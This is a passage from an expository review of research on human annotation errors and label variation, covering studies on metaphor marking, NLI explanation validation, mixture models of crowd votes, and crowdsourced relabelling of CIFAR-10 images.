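Marta's misplaced click on the cold-soup review is an error by both standards, because she and her friends would all reject that label. Joel's label for "Not cheap, but worth every penny" is an error only by consensus, because he still thinks the review is a complaint. The same is true of any minority label for "I have never had a meal like it" that the annotator sees no reason to change. If errors are concentrated on hard items only when judged by consensus, much of the pattern comes from how researchers define an error.

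### Metaphors that annotators had missed

In *Analyzing Disagreements*, Beigman Klebanov, Beigman and Diermeier (2008) gave nine annotators 151 British newspaper articles containing 2,364 paragraphs. The annotators marked each paragraph that contained a metaphor drawn from love (such as "Euro-flirting"), vehicles (such as Europe as a train that would thunder forward), authority or building. The average annotator found vehicle metaphors, the most common kind, in only 4% of paragraphs. Annotators left paragraphs blank if they found no metaphor, so a blank could mean that they had seen none or had overlooked one. Kappa was 0.66 for love and vehicles, 0.43 for building and 0.39 for authority.

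The researchers first worked out how many annotators had to mark a paragraph before chance became an unlikely explanation. If nine annotators each marked 4% of paragraphs at random, three or more would overlap on about 0.45% of them, or 11 paragraphs, and four or more would overlap on fewer than one. They therefore treated a metaphor as well supported if at least four annotators had marked it.

Seven of the nine annotators later checked a list that combined all the marks with 252 random ones. Nobody had told them about this second task during the first, and they returned to each article after four to eight weeks.

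| Support for the metaphor | People who had not marked it and now accepted it | People who had marked it and now rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of nine annotators | 91% | 4% |
| Three or fewer | 41% | 23% |

The annotators accepted only 6% of the random marks, so they were not approving marks indiscriminately. Beigman Klebanov and colleagues conclude that most of the misses on well-supported metaphors were attention slips. They consider the remaining 9% likely to be genuine differences of opinion.

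The second task was easier than the first, because annotators judged marked paragraphs instead of searching the articles for rare metaphors. Metaphors were also far more common on the list than in the articles, and Caruso and colleagues found that people demand less evidence for a target when targets are common. An annotator who had rejected a borderline metaphor the first time might therefore accept it the second time. This explanation is less likely for metaphors that four or more people had spotted unprompted. Similarly, in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), translation raters who rechecked their own marks benefited mainly by finding errors they had missed.

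The weakly supported metaphors are harder to interpret. Annotators who had marked one of them accepted it 77% of the time on the second look, compared with 41% for those who had not. The two rates would have been equal if every annotator had chosen at random, with the same chance of choosing "metaphor" each time. Some annotators may have held a lasting opinion, or some may have leaned towards "metaphor" more than others.

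A weakly supported metaphor may also be a slip on a clear paragraph rather than a hard case. Suppose an annotator marks a paragraph that plainly contains no metaphor, perhaps by ticking the wrong line. Nobody else marks it, so it joins the weakly supported group, and the annotator withdraws the mark a month later. Part of the 23% may come from such slips.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

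A mark or a label does not show what the annotator was thinking. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of texts and statements from ChaosNLI and to explain each label in one sentence. Annotators could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw all the explanations for an item together, including their own, without names.

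Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it accepts their own explanation in a second round. In one example, annotators compared a text saying that Jesuits in Asia had made little effort to convert local people with a statement that the Jesuits' presence had helped to convert them. All four annotators chose "contradicts", but one also chose "follows" and explained that "the speaker does not understand". Nobody accepted that explanation in the second round, including the person who wrote it. The explanation has no connection with the text, so the label was probably a slip.

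Another text said that a newspaper product might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the statement said it could cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the text gave no maximum price. A third chose "contradicts" but later rejected the explanation, so that label counts as an error. Yet two of the other three annotators accepted it, so the label would have been valid if they had been the judges.

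This table counts each label once per item, however many annotators gave it:

| Label | First round | Errors by the annotators' own judgement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | 263 | 53 | 20% |
| Neither | 403 | 23 | 6% |
| Contradicts | 212 | 53 | 25% |
| All | 878 | 129 | 15% |

The label "neither" was the least likely to be an error, partly because more people tended to choose it for the same item, and all of them had to withdraw it for it to count as an error. But annotators also accepted a larger share of their individual explanations for "neither" (94%) than for "follows" (84%) or "contradicts" (82%).

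Removing the 129 errors reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, which left much of the variation in place. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Validation by the other annotators would have removed 236 labels instead of 129 and raised alpha to 0.69.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues took the 100 labels with the fewest votes from ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers and found that the annotators who had given those labels judged 35 of them to be errors. A random selection would have contained about 15. Unpopular labels were therefore more likely to be mistakes, but the annotators still defended the other 65.

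All 500 items came from a collection in which the original annotators had disagreed, so VariErr cannot show how often people withdraw labels on clear items. Rejecting an explanation is also not quite the same as rejecting a label. One annotator labelled the Jesuit item "contradicts" and gave the explanation "They did not try to expand their territory". The label was plainly right, but the annotator later answered "I don't know" when asked whether the explanation made sense.

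### One dataset and two definitions of error

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used VariErr to compare the two standards. For the consensus standard, they counted a label as an error if it differed from the item's consensus label, which was the one whose explanations had received the most approving judgements. For the second-look standard, they counted a label as an error if the annotator later rejected their own explanation for it. They classed an item as ambiguous if at least one annotator had accepted an explanation for each of two or more labels.

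They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an error are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error, so a 20% error rate means odds of 0.25. The percentages in this table are rough conversions of their estimates for a typical annotator.

| Standard | Error rate on unambiguous items | Error rate on ambiguous items | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 6% | 35% | 9.05 |
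| Annotator's own later judgement | 8% | 6% | 0.68 |

Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error when labels were judged against the consensus, but lower odds when annotators judged their own labels. The 95% confidence interval of the odds ratio for self-judged errors is 0.50 to 0.92, so the odds could be lower by as much as 50% or as little as 8%. Chew and colleagues suggest that annotators saw their own decisions on ambiguous items as coherent even when others disagreed.

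They also estimated how much error rates varied between items and between annotators. When errors were judged against the consensus, rates varied more between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 between annotators. When annotators judged their own explanations, the standard deviations were 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators. An annotator one standard deviation above the average on this scale would reject about 21% of their own explanations, and an annotator one standard deviation below it would reject about 2%.

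An annotator who readily admits mistakes will appear more error-prone than a stubborn one who makes just as many, so the tenfold difference need not mean that some people made ten times as many mistakes. With only four annotators, one unusually self-critical person could account for much of the variation.

Sentence length and the number of shared words, names or figures did not reliably predict errors against the consensus. The odds of such an error were 22% higher when a negation appeared in only one of the two texts, but this effect disappeared once the model included ambiguity. A noise model that predicts errors from such surface features would therefore do badly on these data.

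### How the coding shapes both results

Chew and colleagues used the annotators' own judgements to determine both ambiguity and what counted as an error. For example, suppose three friends label a review "not a complaint", Joel labels it "complaint", and everyone later accepts the explanations for "not a complaint".

| | Joel stands by his explanation | Joel rejects it, and so does everyone else |
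|---|---|---|
| Type of item | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
| Joel's label against the consensus | Error | Error |
| Joel's label by his own judgement | No error | Error |

The labels are the same in both columns, and only Joel's second opinion has changed. An ambiguous item has at least two different labels, so at least one must differ from the consensus and count as an error. An unambiguous item may have no errors, since everyone may have given it the same label. A high odds ratio therefore results partly from the definition.

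The definition has the opposite effect on the second odds ratio, lowering it. When Joel rejects his explanation, he commits an error by his own standard and also helps make the item unambiguous, so errors of this kind tend to end up in the unambiguous group. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of ambiguity comes from the annotations, and they present it as a description of where errors cluster, not as a cause.

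Their consensus model scores each label twice. The first score records whether the label matches the consensus, and the second reverses that result if the annotator later rejected the label's explanation. Joel's withdrawn "complaint" is therefore an error in the first score and correct in the second, which removes still more errors from unambiguous items. Because each label is counted twice, the model's 3,814 observations represent only 1,907 labels, so the confidence interval for the ratio of 9.05 (7.31 to 11.20) is probably too narrow.

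### Who accepts whose explanations

Chew and colleagues also tested whether the annotators behaved as if each item had one true label. If it did, they reasoned, the main differences in acceptance should be between items, because some would confuse everyone. If annotators had their own stable interpretations, the differences should depend mainly on who wrote an explanation and on which pairs of people tended to agree. They modelled the chance that one annotator would accept another's explanation and split its variation into four parts:

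| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| The person judging the explanation | 1.08 |
| The item | 0.97 |
| The particular pair of writer and judge | 0.48 |
| The person who wrote the explanation | 0.13 |

A typical judge accepted about 90% of explanations. A judge one standard deviation stricter would accept about 76%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept about 97%.

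Annotators could disagree completely about which explanations to accept. In one item, Tommy "brought the picture down with terrific force on his head", and the statement was that Tommy had hurt his head. One annotator rejected all five explanations, including their own, while another accepted all five, even though some supported "follows", some "neither" and some "contradicts".

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe the task better than a single shared truth. The figures only partly support this conclusion. Variation between items was almost as large as variation between judges, while who wrote an explanation hardly mattered. The judges could have differed only in how strict they were, not in how they read the texts.

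The variation between pairs is better evidence of shared interpretations, but it was smaller, and there were only 16 pairs. In four of them, a person judged their own explanations. If people are kinder to their own work, their leniency would create some variation between pairs even if nobody shared an interpretation. Chew and colleagues add that two people may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training. They describe the test as evidence for human label variation, not proof of it.

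### Forty-eight disagreements about fact-checking notes

Annotators can also discuss their differences and try to work out what caused each one. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, developed a system for reusing Community Notes, the short corrections that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. The system looked for posts on another network, Bluesky, to which an existing note might apply. Two annotators independently checked 186 of its matches and disagreed about 48, giving a kappa of 0.297. After discussion, the disagreements fell into these groups:

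| Cause | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| Whether the post made or implied a factual claim | 14 (29%) |
| A reading or attention error, such as overlooking a clause | 13 (27%) |
| Other causes, including an unclear subject or time frame and differences in background knowledge | 21 (44%) |

About a quarter of the disagreements were therefore slips or misreadings, and the rest came mostly from unclear posts or different interpretations. If each of these 13 disagreements involved one wrong label, the annotators made such errors on about 3.5% of their 372 labels. The figure could be higher, because two people who overlook the same clause will agree, and the discussion will miss their error.

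Half of the disagreements involved just two notes, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity of those notes. They do not give separate causes for these 24 cases, so the attention errors may have been spread more evenly than the rest. The ambiguity may instead have made readers more likely to overlook a clause.

### What a second look can miss

An annotator's second look catches slips better than it catches bias, and it can also miss errors on hard items that have a right answer. For example, someone who miscounts the negatives in a sentence may miscount them again. If hard items produce more of these repeated errors, self-correction will underestimate the share of errors that fall on hard items.

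A changed label may be a new slip rather than a correction. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 clear reviews twice and slips on 1% of them each time. About 20 labels will differ between the two rounds, but the first label will be right in about half of those cases. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning from Klaus Krippendorff that repeating the work can lead to carelessness and lower standards. Showing annotators their earlier labels, as the metaphor study and VariErr did, makes a correction easier to recognise, but annotators may then defer to what they are shown.

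The same person's judgement of a hard item can also vary without any slip. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) describes five annotators who each scored 60 images a second time. Their second scores had an average rank correlation of 0.788 with their first, compared with 0.673 between different annotators.

Some of the changes an annotator makes on a second pass follow a pattern. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The two sequences of labels were similar but offset by one step. Isolated slips would not produce such a shift, although the study had only one human reader.

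When researchers recheck only disputed items, chance alone will tend to make the second round look better. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored texts for how subjective they were. Their scores changed most on the texts they had originally disagreed on, and they agreed much more closely the second time. An unusually large disagreement is often partly due to chance, so the next pair of scores will usually be closer even if nobody has thought harder. The annotators also rescored texts they had originally agreed on. Those scores moved too, mostly by up to 25 points, which gives some idea of how much change to expect without any dispute.

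Removing withdrawn labels does not necessarily improve training data. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) trained two small language models on VariErr's labels and tested how well they predicted the votes of 100 crowdworkers on other items. When the researchers removed the labels that annotators had withdrawn, the F1 score fell from 0.584 to 0.550 for one model and from 0.625 to 0.613 for the other. The predicted vote proportions also moved further from the real ones.

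Zuo and colleagues then had larger language models judge the explanations and removed the labels that these models rejected. This raised the F1 score in all 24 comparisons, to as much as 0.642 and 0.676 for the two small models. But in 23 of the 24, it also moved the predicted proportions further from the real ones.

These results do not show that the withdrawn labels were correct, because the crowdworkers' votes contain mistakes too. The training method also gave equal weight to every label remaining on an item. If two people chose "neither" and one chose "follows", each label got half the weight, and removing "follows" left "neither" with all of it. That could make the predictions too one-sided even if the removed label was an error.

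The results of the metaphor study and VariErr seem to conflict. In the metaphor study, annotators withdrew their own marks almost six times as often on weakly supported metaphors as on well-supported ones, but VariErr's annotators withdrew labels slightly less often on ambiguous items than on unambiguous ones. Both comparisons depend on how the researchers grouped the items. In the metaphor study, a mistaken mark on a clear paragraph counts as weakly supported, while in VariErr withdrawing a label can cause an item to be classed as unambiguous.

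A fairer test would measure each item's difficulty using other people's labels, so that the difficulty would not change if one of the four annotators withdrew a label. Every item in VariErr already has votes from 100 crowdworkers. The test would still need some clear items for comparison, which VariErr does not have.

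## Whether items or annotators explain the pattern of votes

If ten people label an item and five say "yes", the item may be hard, or some of the ten may be careless. It is impossible to tell which from that item's votes alone, but votes on hundreds of items can help.

*Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2010) used the 800 test items of an early benchmark for textual entailment (also called natural language inference). In one item, the text reports what the Cavern Club paid the Beatles for evening and lunchtime sessions, and the statement is that the Beatles perform at the Cavern. A total of 441 crowdworkers supplied 20 yes-or-no labels per item, at a cost of $80.

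### Two coins or three

They analysed only how many "yes" votes each item received. In their model, every item belongs to one of a few types, and each type has its own coin. If a share θₜ of the items belongs to type t, and that type's coin comes up "yes" with probability pₜ, the chance that an item gets j "yes" votes out of ten is

P(j) = Σₜ θₜ × C(10, j) × pₜ^j × (1 − pₜ)^(10 − j)

Statisticians call this a mixture of binomials. Under class-conditional noise, the mixture would need only two binomials, one for items whose true answer is "yes" and one for items whose true answer is "no".

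The researchers randomly divided each item's 20 votes into two sets of ten and fitted the model to one set. They measured the mismatch between predicted and observed counts with the chi-squared statistic, and rejected a model if chance would produce a mismatch that large less than 5% of the time. The best pair of coins had a chi-squared of 73.66, above the limit of 14.07, so they rejected it. Three coins had a chi-squared of 5.09, below their limit of 11.07, and also fitted the other ten votes.

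The fitted values show why two coins fail:

| "Yes" votes out of ten | Items predicted with two coins | Items predicted with three coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 38 |
| 5 | 23 | 47 |
| 10 | 89 | 98 |

The two-coin model produces only half as many even splits as the better-fitting model, and also fewer unanimous votes. Moving both coins' probabilities closer to one half would produce more even splits but further reduce the number of unanimous votes.

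### Counting the errors

We can also use the three fitted coins to estimate where errors fall. The estimate assumes that each item gets one label and that every hard item has a right answer, "yes" for half of them and "no" for the rest.

| Type of item | Items | Chance of a "yes" vote | Expected wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "no" | 343 | 0.20 | 67.8 |
| Hard | 159 | 0.55 | 79.5 |
| Clear "yes" | 298 | 0.89 | 31.5 |

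The error rate is 50% on hard items and 15.5% on clear ones, so class-conditional noise describes these data poorly. But there are four times as many clear items, and these 641 items have about 99 errors, compared with about 80 on the hard ones. Hard items therefore account for 45% of the errors. Even if all the hard items had the same right answer, their share of the errors would stay between 42% and 47%.

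The number of hard items is uncertain. A version of the model with only 110 of them also passes the test, although its published item counts add up to 810 instead of 800. This version implies roughly 114 errors on clear items and 55 on hard ones, so hard items would account for about a third of the errors. If the hard items had no right answer, all the errors would be on clear items.

These estimates also contradict the coin-flip model's assumption that nobody makes errors on easy items, since they put annotators' error rate on the clear "no" items at about one in five.

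The balance changes if a project combines several labels by majority vote. This table uses the same fitted coins and breaks ties at random:

| Labels per item | Wrong results on clear items | Wrong results on hard items | Share on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 80 | 45% |
| 3 | 44 | 80 | 65% |
| 10 | 7 | 80 | 92% |

Voting removes most errors from clear items because most annotators get those right. It doesn't help on hard items, where the majority is as likely to be wrong as a single annotator. Most errors in individual labels can therefore be on clear items, while almost all errors in the final labels of the same dataset are on hard ones. The estimate of 87 wrong results for ten votes is somewhat high but roughly the right size. The actual majority votes differed from the experts' reference labels on about 60 items in one set and 74 in the other.

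### Items that divided the crowd

Some disagreements with the experts may not be errors. In one hard item, the text reports that Sirhan shot Kennedy in Los Angeles, and the statement is that Sirhan killed Kennedy. The experts labelled this "yes" under guidelines that accepted very probable conclusions and assumed common background knowledge. The crowdworkers were instructed to assume they knew nothing beyond the text, which does not mention Kennedy's death. A worker who followed these instructions carefully could say "no", which would count as an error against the experts' label.

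Another text, which reports that Bush returned to the White House late on Saturday, is paired with the statement that Bush left the White House. The experts chose "no", although he must have left in order to return. Whether the statement follows depends on what time it refers to.

A fair-coin model matches the total votes on such items, but that doesn't establish how each person decided. If 55% of people would always say "yes" and the other 45% "no", the votes would look the same as if everybody were guessing. The totals are therefore as compatible with human label variation as with guessing.

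The benchmark's makers had already removed about 400 items because experts disagreed about them or an organiser found them doubtful. The remaining hard items were apparently harder for crowdworkers than for this small group of experts. A dataset without such filtering would probably contain more hard items.

The third coin also need not represent a distinct kind of item, because a gradual range of difficulty would produce more split votes than a two-coin model predicts. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman tested models with two and three types but none with a continuous range of difficulty.

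### What vote counts reveal about annotators

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also considered whether differences between annotators could explain the votes without a third type of item. They argued that the counts would then follow two bell curves, but the best pair fitted badly, with a chi-squared of 36.77, above the limit of 11.07.

Their derivation has a gap, because the theorem they rely on describes the average count over many items, not how counts vary between items. But a simpler argument supports their conclusion. Suppose half of a large crowd is right 95% of the time and the other half 65%. A randomly chosen annotator is then right 80% of the time. If ten random annotators label each item, the number of correct votes has the same distribution as if everyone were right 80% of the time. Differences in ability therefore can't produce the extra split votes.

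By the same argument, vote counts contain almost no information about how much annotators differ, so the success of the three-coin model is evidence that items vary but not that annotators are alike.

This limits what the researchers could learn from an earlier set of labels. In 2008, Rion Snow and colleagues had collected ten labels for each of the 800 items from 164 crowdworkers, and the three coins did not fit those votes. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman found that the coins did fit if about a fifth of the annotators ignored the items and said "yes" 74% of the time, with a chi-squared of 14.63, just below the limit of 15.51. But a crowd in which everyone paid attention but was less accurate could produce the same counts, with coins of 0.31, 0.59 and 0.86. To identify inattentive people, researchers need to know who gave each label. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite an analysis by Bob Carpenter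 that used this information and also found many random guessers.

Under either explanation, the less accurate crowd's errors are more evenly spread. Its coins imply about 148 errors on clear items and 80 on hard ones, so only 35% of its errors are on hard items.

The group of workers mattered even when the instructions and pay were the same. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman had collected their own 20 labels in two batches, and a three-coin model that fitted one batch failed on the other, perhaps because different people were online at different times. They therefore mixed the batches before dividing the votes. Their successful check on the second set of votes shows that the model works for other votes from the same mixed crowd, but not that it would work for a new crowd.

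### Predicting a hidden vote

Paun and colleagues used the information about who gave each label when they compared six models on four datasets, including the 2008 entailment labels. One model gives all annotators the same error rates and all items of a class the same difficulty. Another lets difficulty vary by item but treats annotators as interchangeable. Three describe annotators individually, including Dawid and Skene's method and a version of it that pulls each person's estimated error rates towards the crowd's average. The sixth accounts for both differences between annotators and item difficulty.

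The researchers hid a fifth of each annotator's labels at a time, fitted the models to the rest, and calculated the probability each model assigned to the hidden labels. The table gives their scores for four of the models, converted to a typical probability per label (a geometric mean). "Annotators only" is the version of Dawid and Skene's method that uses the crowd's average.

| What the model includes | Textual entailment | Order of events | Word meanings |
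|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55% | 56% | 93% |
| Item difficulty only | 55% | 56% | 93% |
| Annotators only | 62% | 77% | 94% |
| Both | 62% | 77% | 94% |

Adding item difficulty made almost no difference, whether or not the model included annotators. Including annotators in the model helped considerably except on word meanings, where every annotator was more than 95% accurate. The pattern was similar for the final labels on the entailment items. The two models in the table that included annotators matched the experts' labels on 93% of items, majority voting on 90%, and the model with only item difficulty on 89%. The fourth dataset, from an online game, had too few labels per item and annotator to fit the models that included item difficulty.

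This result is compatible with the evidence for a third type of item, because predicting hidden votes is a weak test of difficulty. The models had only about eight votes on each entailment item, while each annotator had labelled 49 items on average. With coins of 0.31, 0.59 and 0.86 for the three types, even a forecaster who knew which coin applied would give the hidden votes a typical probability of only 58%. Knowing that an annotator answers almost at random is more useful for predicting that person's next vote.

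Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, also found small gains from modelling difficulty. They tested models from educational testing in which the chance of a correct label depends on the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty. Models of this kind inferred the most accurate labels on four of six datasets, but by small margins. On photographs of animals that are easy to confuse, majority voting had an F1 score of 0.81. Modelling ability and difficulty together raised this to about 0.82, while Dawid and Skene's method, which records which species each person confuses, reached 0.84. Combining the two approaches gave 0.85.

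Wullschleger and colleagues also compared estimates made with and without reference labels. The two sets generally agreed well on annotators' abilities but less consistently on items' difficulties. This may be partly because most of the datasets had between three and ten labels per item, while an annotator typically gave many more. Difficulty can strongly affect the votes even when there are too few votes per item to estimate it well.

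An item term sometimes improves predictions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared models of ratings that included items with two raters. A model with a separate term for each of those items predicted the ratings much better than one with terms only for annotators, and ratings varied more between items than between annotators in five of the seven categories. But both raters of an item share its term, so the term can also capture real differences in the ratings the items deserved. Variation between items is evidence of varying difficulty only if the modelled outcome is an error or a disagreement.

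### Predicting disagreement from the text

Error rates can vary from item to item without being predictable from the items' visible features. For a noise model, predictability matters as much as variation, because a project with one label per item has no split votes to show which items are hard and would have to recognise them from the text or image.

Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether words such as "no", "every", "most" and "only" predict disagreement among annotators on ChaosNLI's items from SNLI and MNLI. These words change which conclusions a sentence supports. "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "no dogs bark" implies that no puppies bark, not that no animals bark. People who lose track of such words might choose the wrong label. Choi wrote a program to find the words and measured disagreement by entropy,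 which is 0 when everyone chooses the same label and about 1.58 when three labels are equally common.

Statements with these words attracted slightly more disagreement. About 64% of the time, a random statement with such a word has higher entropy than a random statement without one. But the program sometimes misclassified statements, and Choi calculated that errors at plausible rates could account for most of the difference if the misclassified statements happened to be ones that inflated it.

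The wording of individual items did little to predict how much annotators disagreed on them. The type of statement explained about 3.5% of the variation in entropy, and a model with 20 features of the text and statement explained 5%. Given one item with above-median disagreement and one with below-median disagreement, the features identified the more disputed item about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

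Two examples show how the predictor fails. In one, the text describes tourist information offices as very helpful, and the statement is that some of them are very unhelpful. The statement has no word like "no", "every", "most" or "only", but annotators were split, with 25 choosing "follows", 49 "neither" and 26 "contradicts". In the other, the statement "I discovered what nothing was when I moved out there" contains "nothing", but 80 of 100 annotators agreed that it followed from the text.

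Choi also used VariErr to check for labels that the annotators themselves later judged to be errors. Among items with more than one original label, 40% of those with the relevant words had at least one such error, compared with 33% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance.

These features were deliberately narrow, and differences in disagreement are harder to predict in ChaosNLI because it contains only items that had divided their original annotators. The result still agrees with what Chew and colleagues found when they tried to predict errors from sentence length and shared words.

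Richer descriptions of a text predict disagreement better. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained models on numerical representations of the meaning of online comments to predict how much people's ratings would differ. For their best models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.39 for offensive language, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity. The models left most of the variation unexplained and tended to underestimate disagreement on comments that divided people into opposing camps.

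Some of the unexplained variation is chance. The offensive-language and toxicity datasets had only four or five ratings per comment, so a comment's measured disagreement would change considerably with different raters, and no model could predict that variation. The highest correlation was for hate speech, which had about eleven ratings per comment. Chance explains much less in ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item, so the weak results there probably reflect the features.

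A text's effect can also depend on who reads it. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed ratings of harmful language using more than 300 linguistic features along with annotators' backgrounds and attitudes. In a set of Reddit comments, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. A model that gave each item one difficulty and each annotator one level of strictness could not represent this difference. The influential features also varied considerably between datasets, so a feature that predicts difficult items in one collection may not do so in another.

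## Whether human error rates differ between images of the same class

Under class-conditional noise, a blurred photograph of a deer and a sharp one are equally likely to get a wrong label. Testing this requires a reference label for every image and enough human labels to distinguish a difficult image from one mislabelled by chance. Large sets of photographs with crowdsourced labels nearly meet both conditions. In medical screening, a later diagnosis can also serve as a reference label independent of the annotators' opinions.

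### Three labels for each of 50,000 photographs

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles, in ten classes of equal size. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to relabel its 50,000 training images, creating CIFAR-10N. Workers earned $0.03 for every ten images, which they had to finish within two minutes, and the busiest workers shared a bonus. Three different people labelled each image, and 747 took part in total. The researchers blocked anyone whose answers followed a fixed pattern but did not otherwise remove inaccurate workers.

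The reference labels are the original CIFAR-10 labels. Students produced these by rejecting any images that did not belong among those that search engines returned for a class name. The students were therefore checking a proposed label, while the crowdworkers had to choose one. This difference can create apparent errors in CIFAR-100N, a companion dataset with 100 classes. If a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, its reference label is usually "flatfish", and a worker who answers "man" counts as wrong. An image can have a high error rate because it shows two things, even if both are easy to recognise.

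In CIFAR-10N, about 17.7% of single labels were wrong. A majority vote reduced this to 9.0%, and 40.2% of images had at least one wrong label.

### Comparing groups of similar images

Three labels are too few to estimate a single image's error rate, so Wei and colleagues pooled similar images. They trained a classifier on the reference labels and used the visual features it extracted from each image to divide every class into five groups with similar features. For each group, they calculated how often workers chose each of the ten labels.

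They then simulated class-conditional noise with the same average transition matrix as the human labels. For each group, they measured the distance between the human and simulated label frequencies:

d = Σⱼ (humanⱼ − simulatedⱼ)²

Suppose workers label 30% of one group of deer images "horse" and 65% correctly, while the simulation gives 15% and 80%. If the frequencies of the other labels match, the distance is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

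Some distance would arise by chance, so the researchers needed a baseline. They altered the images slightly, which changed the groupings, and measured how far the simulated frequencies moved from one grouping to another. They did this ten times and used a t-test to compare these baseline distances with the distances between the human labels and the simulation. The distances for the human labels were far larger (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶), so the researchers rejected the class-conditional hypothesis. When they tested each class separately, the difference was significant for nine of the ten classes, all except "automobile".

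The p-value exaggerates the strength of the evidence. A t-test requires independent measurements, but the ten repetitions used the same photographs and human labels, producing 500 distances from about 50 groups of images. The baseline may also be too low. If the researchers regrouped a single set of simulated labels, the baseline would leave out most of the chance variation between two separate sets. A better test would be to shuffle the human labels among the images of each class many times and measure how often chance alone produced differences between groups as large as those observed.

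The conclusion that human error rates differ between images of the same class is still probably right. With about 1,000 images per group and one label each, chance would typically move a group's error rate by only about 1.2 percentage points. Wei and colleagues report clearly visible differences between groups in the human labels and almost none in the simulated labels.

However, the test does not show that errors fall on hard images. If workers mislabelled 20% of the deer in each of two groups, but called them horses in one group and dogs in the other, both groups would differ from the average pattern. The test would then reject class-conditional noise even though the error rates were identical. A non-significant result is equally inconclusive, because hard images might be spread evenly over the five groups. In CIFAR-100N, about half the classes showed no significant difference, but each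 class had only 500 images, a tenth as many as in CIFAR-10N.

### How often all three labels were right

The published error rates allow a simpler check of whether errors cluster on particular images. If every label had the same 17.7% chance of being wrong, regardless of the image, all three of an image's labels would be right on 0.823³, or about 55.8%, of images. Clustering would raise that share. In an extreme case, all errors would fall on 35.3% of the images, which workers would mislabel half the time. All three labels would then be right on the remaining 64.7% of images and on an eighth of the 35.3%, or 69.1% in total.

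The actual figure was 59.8%, about 30% of the way from the first figure to the second. Errors therefore cluster on some images, but many also fall elsewhere. These are some of the patterns that could produce the published error rates:

| Assumed pattern of errors | Images with three correct labels |
|---|---|
| The same risk for every image | 55.8% |
| 5% of labels wrong in half the classes, 30.3% in the others | 59.8% |
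| Half the labels wrong on 15% of images, 12% wrong on the rest | 59.8% |
| Half the labels wrong on 35.3% of images, none wrong on the rest | 69.1% |

The second row matches the actual figure even though it has no variation within a class, so this check alone cannot rule out class-conditional noise. Some of the clustering comes from differences between classes, since workers confused cars and trucks with each other much more often than most other pairs, and preferred "horse" to "deer". The labels are public, so anyone could repeat the calculation within each class to remove this effect.

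If the third row is roughly right, hard images account for 42% of the errors. That is close to the 45% implied by the three-coin model of the textual entailment votes, although both figures depend on treating items as either hard or clear.

Differences between workers also affect the check. Wei and colleagues divided the images at random into ten batches, and the average error rate ranged from 13% to 25% across them. Because the division was random, these differences between batches probably come from the workers. Applying the calculation to each batch separately raises the expected figure only from 55.8% to 56.1%, so the differences explain little of the clustering.

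In the worst batch, all three labels were right on 40.6% of images, fewer than the 42.0% expected if errors were independent. Careless workers could explain this. Suppose each image gets one label from a worker who is wrong half the time and two from workers who are wrong 10% of the time. All three labels will be right on 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5%, of images. If all three workers had the average error rate of 23.3%, the figure would be 45.1%. Nobody labels the same image twice, so a careless worker's errors are spread over many images, which can hide some of the clustering of errors on hard ones. The published figures for the batch are slightly inconsistent, because the share of unanimous images, 40.2%, is lower than the share with three correct labels, but both are under 42.0%.

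### Fifty labels per photograph

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 human labels for the 10,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's test set. The labels came from 2,571 people, and each image received between 47 and 63. Participants had no time limit, and the ten possible answers appeared in shuffled positions. About one trial in twenty showed an obvious image, and the researchers removed 14 people who got more than a quarter of these wrong. They chose small photographs partly because people make too few errors on sharp ones to study easily.

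About 5% of individual labels in CIFAR-10H are wrong, according to Wei and colleagues. If those errors were spread evenly across images, only about 7% of images would have 51 correct votes out of 51, but people were unanimous on 36%.

Singh and Pakrashi measured disagreement by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average across all images was 0.075. With 51 votes, one stray vote gives an entropy of 0.042 and two stray votes for the same class give 0.072. Most of the 6,435 divided images scored below the average, so they had only one or two stray votes each. There were about 25,600 wrong votes, so at least three quarters of them fell on less than a third of the images. This estimate assumes that nearly unanimous votes match the reference label.

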